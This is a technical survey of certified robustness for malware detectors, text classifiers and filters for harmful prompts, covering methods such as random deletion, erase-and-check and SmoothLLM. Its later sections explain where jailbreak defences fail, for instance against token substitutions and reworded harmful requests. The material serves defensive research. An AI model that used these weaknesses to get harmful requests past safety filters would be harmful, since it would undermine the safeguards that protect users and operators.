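Microsoft has used monotone models in its Defender antivirus since late 2018, sometimes combined with ordinary ones. The monotone models catch less malware overall, but on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model stopped. Unlike Incer and colleagues' detector, they don't use digital signatures as features, because attackers have obtained trusted certificates by impersonating registered businesses.

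## Deleting words to certify text classifiers

Voting over reduced copies also works on text, with words deleted instead of bytes. Texts are much shorter than programs, so each copy must keep a larger share of its words to remain classifiable, and certified radii are usually between two and eight words. These radii still cover a larger share of the input than those of malware detectors. Six words are 2.6% of an average e-mail in one test collection, whereas 137 bytes are about 0.06% of a typical Sleipnir2 program.

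### Masking words

RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) applies Levine and Feizi's random masking to words. *RobustMask* (2025), which masks words to protect document-ranking systems, gives the intuition that attackers select a few words that work together, and a random mask is likely to hide at least some of them.

As with bytes, the certificate covers only substitutions, and published attacks on text classifiers do insert words.

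### Random deletion with more than two classes

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues replace masking with random deletion and extend their two-class proof to any number of classes. A news classifier with four topics may pick a winner with less than half the votes, so the proof also needs an upper limit on the runner-up's share.

Suppose the deletion rate is 90%, and the classifier labels 45% of the copies "sport" and 20% "business". If an attacker substitutes one word, 10% of the copies contain the new word. In the worst case, all of these switch from "sport" to "business", and "sport" still wins by 35% to 30%. Two substitutions can affect 19% of the copies, and "business" could then win by 39% to 26%, so the certified radius is 1.

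Let μ₁ be a lower bound on the winner's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The radius against any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions is

r = floor( log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p_del )

With two classes, this is the same as the formula for malware detectors under a simple majority.

A word here is anything between two spaces, so several typos in one word count as one edit. Splitting a word with a space counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

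### Radii on five collections

For a unanimous vote, the formula gives a maximum certified radius of 3 words at 80% deletion, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pre-trained Transformer, as the base classifier. The table shows the median certified radius in words, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Collection | Average words | 80% deletion | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
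| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 2 (93.3%) | 3 (91.7%) | 3 (87.8%) | 0 (25%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 1 (89.6%) | 2 (88.3%) | 3 (85.6%) | 6 (68.0%) |
| SpamAssassin (e-mails) | 228 | 3 (97.8%) | 6 (97.8%) | 10 (97.8%) | 25 (84.2%) |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 3 (98.9%) | 6 (98.3%) | 10 (96.1%) | 19 (86.9%) |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 2 (95.6%) | 5 (93.2%) | 8 (92.1%) | 16 (85.8%) |

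In their main comparison with RanMASK, Huang and colleagues used a rate of 80% for AG-News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other collections. Deletion had a median radius of 2 on AG-News and IMDB, 6 on SpamAssassin and LUN, and 8 on SatNews. RanMASK had the same medians except on SatNews, where its median was 7. Deletion was also 0.2 to 2 percentage points more accurate on every collection except AG-News, where RanMASK was 0.6 points more accurate. So on most of these collections, the certificate can also cover insertions and deletions without a smaller median radius or lower accuracy.

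Masking has an advantage on short texts because it preserves their length and the positions of the remaining words. On AG-News at a rate of 90%, its median radius was 4, compared with 3 for deletion. On long texts, the many mask symbols may interfere with classification. At 95% masking, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

E-mails reach the maximum radius at 90% deletion because nearly all copies agree. Copies of film reviews agree less often, and a radius of 2 at this rate means that the winning label has only about 69% to 77% of the votes. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single word such as "not", which is missing from nine out of ten copies. On AG-News at 99% deletion, the average copy has less than one word, so the classifier can only guess among the four topics.

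### Counting the texts inside a certificate

A radius of six edits covers more texts than a radius of six substitutions. Huang and colleagues compare the two using certified cardinality, the number of texts a certificate covers, and assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words.

Substituting one word in a 38-word text can produce about 1.9 million variants (38 positions times 50,264 other words). If the single edit can also be an insertion or a deletion, the total roughly doubles to 3.9 million, mostly because a new word can go in any of 39 places.

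The number of certified texts grows very fast with the radius. On SpamAssassin, raising the median radius from 6 to 10 words raised the median cardinality from about 10^39 to 10^67, or about seven powers of ten per word. Huang and colleagues report that on SatNews, deletion certifies up to 10^10 times as many texts as masking at the same accuracy, which corresponds to between one and two words of radius.

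Almost all of the texts counted in the cardinality are strings of unrelated words that no attacker would send. The cardinality also depends on the assumed vocabulary, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by about 64 at a radius of 6. But cardinality understates the benefit of covering insertions. On SpamAssassin at a radius of 6, the cardinality for deletion is only about 15 times that for masking, even though the masking certificate does not cover even one inserted word.

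### Attacks on the smoothed classifiers

Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on both methods at a rate of 90%. Clare and BAE-I can insert words, BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace them, and DeepWordBug changes letters. They attacked each smoothed classifier directly and also tested it on texts that had fooled the unsmoothed network. In one example, Clare fooled an unprotected spam filter by inserting two words into an e-mail for which the smoothed classifier had a certified radius of 3.

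With five collections, this gives 50 comparisons. Huang and colleagues report that deletion was more robust than masking in 38, although their listed accuracies give 37. Against direct attacks that replaced words or changed letters, deletion was more robust on all five collections. Against direct attacks with Clare and BAE-I, it was more robust on LUN and SatNews but less robust on the other three.

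This result is surprising because only deletion has a certificate that covers insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute it to their time limit. They stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Queries take about three times as long with masking as with deletion, so attackers could make fewer of them against masking. On AG-News, the Clare attack made an average of 4,253 queries against masking and 8,891 against deletion.

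A later test in *AdaptDel* supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues limited each attack to two hours and 3,000 queries. The table shows accuracy on IMDB after each attack.

| Attack | No smoothing, 10 minutes | Masking, 10 minutes | Deletion, 10 minutes | Masking, 2 hours | Deletion, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| BAE-I | 28.1% | 81.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
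| BERT-Attack | 9.2% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 54.0% |

With more time, masking loses its lead against Clare and BAE-I. The two-hour test used only 200 reviews, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. In the same test, a network trained on perturbed inputs (adversarial training) kept 73% accuracy under BAE-I but only 6% under BERT-Attack, while the smoothed classifiers kept more than half.

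### Letting the deletion rate depend on length

At 95% deletion, an average SatNews article keeps 19 words and an average AG-News item keeps two. Long texts can therefore tolerate higher rates than short ones. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, sets the rate for a text of n words to

max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

where p_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is the average number of words that a long text keeps. With p_min = 90% and k = 23, a 230-word review loses 90% of its words, a 460-word review 95% and a 920-word review 97.5%.

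The earlier proof doesn't work when the deletion rate depends on the text's length. Inserting a word makes the text longer, which raises the deletion rate. This changes the probability of each copy that both texts can produce by a factor that depends on how many words the copy keeps, whereas with a fixed rate the factor is the same for all of these copies.

Suppose the rate is 1 − 2/n, so that the four-word text "this film is great" loses half of its words on average. It has 16 equally likely copies. An attacker inserts a fifth word, which raises the rate to 60%:

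| Words kept | Number of copies | Probability of each, original | Probability of each, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.25% | 1.54% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25% | 2.30% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.25% | 3.46% |
| 1 | 4 | 6.25% | 5.18% |
| 0 | 1 | 6.25% | 7.78% |

If 11 of the 16 copies vote "positive", the worst case is that they are the 11 longest, because those lose the most probability. Their combined share falls from 68.75% to 31.5%. At a fixed rate of 50%, it would fall to 34.4%.

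Huang and colleagues find this worst case in general by treating it as a knapsack problem, in which one selects items by weight and value:

1. Each copy that both texts can produce is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original text, and its value is its probability under the altered text.
2. The winning label's items must have a total weight of at least μ − 1 + p^(n−L), as in the fixed-rate proof. Here μ is the winner's vote share, p is the original text's deletion rate and L is the length of the longest common subsequence.
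3. The lowest total value that meets this requirement is the share the label is sure to keep. To find it, the method starts with the longest copies if the rate has risen, or the shortest if it has fallen, and adds copies until it reaches the required weight.
4. It rounds the last group of copies down, so the bound may be slightly too low but never too high. A similar calculation gives the largest possible share for the runner-up.

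The result depends only on the vote shares, the two lengths and L, so the method does not have to examine individual texts. If the deletion rate depended on more than length, it would have to check every neighbouring text. To test a radius of 6, the method tries all 28 ways to divide six edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions. It increases the radius until some combination would let the runner-up catch up, then certifies the previous radius. (The published pseudocode returns the failing radius, but the paper's text describes the step correctly.) These calculations take less than 5% of the running time.

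A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table shows mean radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. Masking and fixed deletion use a rate of 90%.

| Collection | Masking | Fixed deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five-class reviews) | 0.61 (57.2%) | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
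| IMDB | 2.33 (86.9%) | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin | 5.09 (97.7%) | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 4.83 (97.9%) | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

Huang and colleagues highlight an increase in median cardinality of up to 30 orders of magnitude. At about seven orders per word, this is a gain of four or five words, and most of it comes from deleting more words overall. On LUN, AdaptDel+ raised the median cardinality from about 10^38 to 10^67, but a fixed rate of 95% reached 10^61 in the *CERT-ED* experiments, with accuracy one point higher than that of AdaptDel+. The comparison on SpamAssassin is similar, and on both datasets AdaptDel+ gains less than one word over a fixed rate.

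Medians do not show the benefit for the longest texts. A fixed rate of 95% has a maximum radius of 13 and a median of 10 on SpamAssassin, so its mean cannot exceed 11.5. AdaptDel+ had a mean of 12.35, so some e-mails had radii that a fixed 95% rate could never certify.

### A certificate for character edits without sampling

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify character edits without voting. Their method, LipsLev, uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If one edit can change the gap between the two highest class scores by at most 1, and the gap is 2.6, two edits cannot close it. The certified radius is the gap divided by the constant, rounded down.

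LipsLev calculates the constant for a convolutional network layer by layer:

1. A table turns each character into a vector. One edit adds, removes or replaces a vector, so the change is at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer reads the vectors in overlapping windows. It can enlarge the change by at most the summed sizes of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window.
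3. The network adds up the outputs from all positions and multiplies the total by the final weights. The difference between the weights of two classes limits the effect on the gap between their scores.
4. The product of these limits is the Lipschitz constant.

Between layers, the method measures changes with a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors.

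Ordinary training makes the constant far too large. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, ordinary networks had constants from 129 to 2,850 and certified nothing. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1. This reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 86–89% to 63–67%.

The table shows the best results for one edit on each collection:

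| Collection | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 character | Certified, 2 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 95.9% | 88.9% | 76.0% |

On Fake-News, certified accuracy was still 24.1% at five edits and 4.3% at ten.

The bound is loose. On AG-News, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the network on every variant one edit away, up to about 86,000 per text, and found 62.1% of the texts safe. LipsLev could prove this for only 38.8%, but took a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

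Random deletion certifies more than LipsLev does, even for character edits. A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits (when it splits a word or joins two), so a certified radius of two words covers it. At 80% deletion, at least half of the AG-News texts have such a radius, and clean accuracy is 93.3%. However, LipsLev's certificate holds with certainty and needs only one run of the network, whereas deletion uses 5,000 copies of each text and allows a 5% chance of error per text.

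LipsLev also doesn't work with Transformers, whose Lipschitz constants have no upper limit. Adding convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

### Edits measured in embedding space

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) claim the first certificates for four kinds of word edits: replacing words with synonyms, reordering, inserting and deleting. Text-CRS represents a text as a fixed number of word vectors, or embeddings, and a list of their positions. It shuffles the positions for both insertions and deletions. It also adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for insertions and blanks out random vectors for deletions.

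The certificate for insertions has two radii, one limiting the sum of all position changes and the other the distance between the old and new vectors. An insertion is safe only if it stays within both. Zhang and colleagues chose the best noise level for each combination of collection, network and edit type, and reported an average certified accuracy of 90.2%, close to the 91.2% clean accuracy of unsmoothed networks. But this average does not measure accuracy at any particular number of inserted or deleted words.

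In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS's certificates for insertions and deletions cover no edits if the attacker may choose the position. Inserting a word at the front of a 50-word input moves the other words back one place and pushes the last one out. Text-CRS counts this as 98 position changes, but its radius for position changes cannot exceed 50. The same calculation gives a radius of zero for insertions and deletions in every text longer than two words. A word inserted near the end causes fewer position changes and may still be covered.

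The calculation is correct for the published formula, but the formula appears stricter than necessary. Against insertions and deletions, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text at random, so the original order cannot influence the vote, and a better proof should need no limit on position changes. The limit on vector distance would remain, and Huang and colleagues calculate that it is also too small to cover an arbitrary inserted word. Text-CRS may therefore give valid guarantees against some insertions, but it does not provide a radius in words comparable to the radii from random deletion.

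### When the correct label changes

Changing "loves" to "hates" can reverse the correct label of a review, and a classifier certified at radius 1 on that review must then mislabel one of the two versions. Higher certified accuracy is therefore not always desirable. Suppose that changing one word can reverse the correct label of 30% of the reviews in a test set. A classifier that never made a mistake would have a certified accuracy of at most 70% at radius 1, and any classifier with a higher figure would mislabel some of the edited reviews. The small radii on IMDB may partly reflect appropriate sensitivity to words that determine the sentiment.

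Attack tests have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether altered texts that had changed a classifier's label still meant roughly the same as the originals, and 73% passed. If the check was accurate, about a quarter of the "successful" attacks had changed the meaning, so the classifier's new label may sometimes have been correct.

One response is to certify only against synonym substitutions. SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, and the synonym part of Text-CRS assume each word can be replaced only by words on a fixed list, so "loves" could become "adores" but not "hates". On IMDB with BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, Text-CRS had a certified accuracy of 89.6% against these substitutions and SAFER had 86.4%.

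This solves the problem only if the lists are good. Zhang and colleagues build them from words with similar vectors and use list sizes of 50 to 250, though most words have far fewer true synonyms. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts, so their vectors can be similar too. The guarantee also fails if the attacker inserts a single word.

Another reply is that some tasks need stability more than others. Huang and colleagues contrast sentiment classification, which can depend on one adjective, with fake news detection, which relies on features spread throughout the text. Spam detection is like fake news detection in this respect, since an advertisement for counterfeit pills usually remains spam after six word changes. If the changes remove the offer, the spammer gains little from getting the message through.

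Stability is less desirable for legitimate e-mails. Changing the account number turns a genuine invoice into fraud with one edit. A filter that labels the original "not spam" with a certified radius of 6 is guaranteed to let the fraudulent version through. Unequal vote thresholds, which Huang and colleagues tested on malware, could reduce this problem by giving "spam" a large radius and "not spam" a small one. The *CERT-ED* experiments treat all labels equally.

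## Erasing tokens to certify filters for harmful prompts

A filter for harmful prompts screens requests before they reach a language model. It mainly needs protection against harmful requests made to look harmless, because hardly anyone tries to make a harmless request look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the majority vote with a stricter rule. Its method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

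### A proof in two lines

The guarantee concerns an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request so that the filter no longer recognises it.

1. If the attacker adds at most d tokens, erasing exactly those tokens restores the original request, so the filter checks it as one of the versions.
2. If the filter flags the original request, it flags this version too, and erase-and-check flags the prompt.

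The proof holds for any added tokens. If the filter is random, as a language model can be, the chance of catching the altered prompt is at least the filter's chance of catching the original. Over a collection of harmful requests, the detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's rate on the unaltered requests, which a defender can measure without generating any attacks.

A filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms.

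### Insertions but not substitutions

Let A B C D stand for the four tokens of a harmful request:

```
two tokens added       A  X  B  C  D  Y
X and Y erased         A  B  C  D

one token replaced     A  X  C  D
X erased               A  C  D
```

Replacing token B removes it from the prompt, and erasing other tokens cannot restore it. The guarantee also fails if the attacker deletes a token or rewords the request, since rewording replaces many tokens at once.

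The proof would extend to one substitution if the filter also flagged every version of the original with one token missing, such as A C D. Kumar and colleagues do not assume this, because part of a harmful request may be harmless. They leave changes to the request itself as an open problem.

Added tokens can also change what a prompt asks for. Someone who pastes in a harmful request and adds "Why should a chatbot refuse this?" is asking a reasonable question. If the filter classifies the pasted request as harmful and the question has at most d tokens, erase-and-check will still flag the whole prompt.

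### Counting the checks

The number of versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add them only at the end, the filter checks d + 1 versions: the prompt itself and the prompt without its last 1, 2, …, d tokens. If the attacker can add them anywhere, the filter has to try erasing every set of up to d tokens. For a 40-token prompt and d = 3, this takes 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 checks.

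| Where the attacker may add up to 3 tokens | Checks for 40 tokens | Checks for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 2,998 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | 10,701 | 166,667,501 |

The procedure can stop at the first flag, so harmless prompts take the longest. They need every check.

### Results with the models of 2023

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to classify prompts, and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller text classifier, on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. To help prevent false alarms on fragments, they also trained DistilBERT to accept harmless prompts with parts erased and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was short and incomplete.

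The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 requests, and DistilBERT detected all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates for every d and every placement of the added tokens. Because DistilBERT's test set had only 120 requests, the model could still miss about 2.5% of similar ones.

These are the results for DistilBERT on harmless prompts, with running times on one A100 GPU:

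| Where tokens may be added | d | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Anywhere | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Anywhere | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Anywhere | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

For tokens added at the end, with d = 20, DistilBERT accepted 98% of harmless prompts and Llama 2 accepted 97%. Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower when a block could go anywhere, and its accuracy and speed became much worse beyond d = 12.

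The short test prompts make the method look faster than it would be in general use. The harmless prompts averaged 14 tokens, so there was usually no block of 20 or 30 tokens to erase, and raising d from 10 to 30 therefore took almost no extra time. These prompts, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie, were also easy to classify.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found a much larger loss of accuracy on 541 instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. With erase-and-check, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.2% to 47.2% for GPT-3.5. They attribute the drop to disruption of the prompt, but erase-and-check either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged. If they ran it as designed, the drop must come from false alarms, which would have blocked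 about 44% of the instructions that Qwen2.5-7B otherwise followed and 25% of those that GPT-3.5 followed.

### One flag or a majority

Majority voting limits the certified radius even when the vote is unanimous. Under the any-version rule, one flagged version is enough to flag the prompt, no matter how many other versions the attacker influences. The only limits on d are how many versions the defender can check and how many false alarms those versions cause.

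Kumar and colleagues compare the two rules for tokens added at the end. With d = 20, there are 21 versions. If an attacker adds 11 tokens, 11 versions still contain at least one of them, and in the worst case the filter accepts them all. The other ten are not a majority, so voting can certify at most ten added tokens, half of d. Certifying ten also requires the filter to recognise the request without its last ten tokens, and the AdvBench requests average only about 16 tokens. In general, the certified length is at most the smaller of d/2 and s − 1, where s is the number of versions of the original request that the filter flags.

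The any-version rule also makes false alarms more likely. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, 21 versions would raise the risk to 2.1%, and 10,701 versions would almost certainly trigger at least one. But the versions overlap heavily, so their errors are not independent. At d = 6, a 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions, yet DistilBERT wrongly flagged only one of the 120 harmless prompts.

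Checking a random sample of the versions saves time but loses most of the guarantee. With a 30% sample, Kumar and colleagues detected more than 90% of harmful prompts that had up to 20 optimised tokens added at the end, taking less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. The sample includes the original request only 30% of the time, so the proof supports a detection rate of at most 30%. Detection above that rate depends on the filter recognising requests that still have some of the added tokens attached.

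### Guarantees that assume a fragile attack

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects the language model itself instead of a separate filter. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply or refuse.

Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, assumes that the attacker's added text is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. From this one can calculate α, the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

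Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and they estimate ε from measured attacks.

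In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, the attacker wrote 100 of them, and SmoothLLM changes 24. For one type of attack on Llama 2, the fitted success rate falls below 5% after six changes, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance that the defence succeeds. By their formula, the attack has at least a 93% chance of failing on each copy, so three copies would be enough to raise the defence's chance of success to 98.6%.

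This figure may be too optimistic because the fitted rate is an average over many attack prompts. Suppose 5% of the prompts always survived the changes and the others never did. The average would still be 5%, but no number of copies would stop the prompts that survive.

Lin and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for a method that first disrupts each copy and then has it rewritten into normal text. A vote over N copies is at least 1 − ε likely to end in refusal if the model refuses each copy with a probability of at least

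1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this is 89%. The theorem describes how reliably a vote reflects the model's behaviour on one prompt, not how many edits leave that behaviour unchanged. Like the SmoothLLM certificates, it depends on a number that defenders can measure only for attacks they already have. Erase-and-check does not require such a number, and its guarantee also covers unseen attacks.

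### Synonyms in place of masks

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, presented at the AAAI conference, a method that certifies word substitutions for language models used as classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words in the text by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them.
2. It makes 1,000 copies and replaces randomly chosen words in each with synonyms.
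3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. A language model labels the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.

With GPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Masking words without synonyms gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80, respectively. Wang and colleagues also present the method as a jailbreak defence, but these radii do not concern filters for harmful prompts.

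The radii also require stronger assumptions than those for masking. The proof for randomized ablation works because a mask reveals nothing about the word it hides. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker's word can influence a copy even when the method has replaced it. Wang and colleagues multiply the usual bound by a stability factor γ between 0 and 1, which enlarges the radius when γ is below 1. To show that grouping enlarges the radius further, they assume that it raises the winner's vote share.

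The first step causes another problem because the radius counts changes to the shortened text, not the full text. One substitution in the full text could make the language model keep different words, which might change several words of the shortened text, much as one changed byte can alter how a disassembler splits the instructions after it.

### Certifying substitutions in harmful prompts

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify robustness to substitutions in harmful prompts without assuming that attacks are fragile. Their detector is a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They run it on a million copies of each prompt, in which every token has a 10% chance of being masked. A second version replaces tokens with random ones at the same rate, and a third changes characters, as SmoothLLM does.

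The smoothed detector flags a prompt if at least 0.0046% of the copies, or 46 in a million, look harmful. This is close to the any-version rule, and the certificate depends on this low threshold. The formula that limits the radius for random deletion also applies to masking, with the masking rate in place of the deletion rate. At 10% masking, a threshold of 0.0046% allows a radius of up to 4 tokens, while a simple majority allows 0. Chen and colleagues also found that the average radius fell to zero when they raised the threshold to 10% or 50%.

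The table shows average certified radii on 50 AdvBench requests:

| What changes in the copies | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Estimated limit set by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The last column gives the largest desirable radius. As with film reviews, changing a single word can change the correct label, for example when "How do I steal a car?" becomes "How do I buy a car?". Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many edits it takes to remove each request's harmful meaning, and the limit is one edit fewer. GPT-4o comes close to this limit on these short requests.

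They chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set. Because the threshold is so low, that rate matters as much as the certified radius.

A separate test with Llama-3-8B left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added padding at the end, and masked a quarter of everything after those ten tokens. The average radius was 6.57 substitutions. The certificate covers only replacements within the padded text, so this result does not mean that the detector can withstand seven added tokens. Erase-and-check with d = 20 covers any 20 tokens added at the end, provided that the filter recognises the original request as harmful.

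### Requests in different words

Rewording can change most of a request's tokens while preserving its meaning, so a certificate that covers only a few edits does not cover such rewording. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested several defences on 100 fluently written harmful prompts and six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, the models complied in 13.33% of cases. The rate was 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and 15.17% with SmoothLLM.

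In the detailed results, three models that refused every prompt without a defence complied with 1% to 11% of them under erase-and-check. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot cause this, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

The lack of improvement is consistent with the proof, because erasing tokens from a reworded request does not restore wording that the filter recognises. A better filter might recognise the reworded request, and erase-and-check would then detect it even with up to d added tokens.
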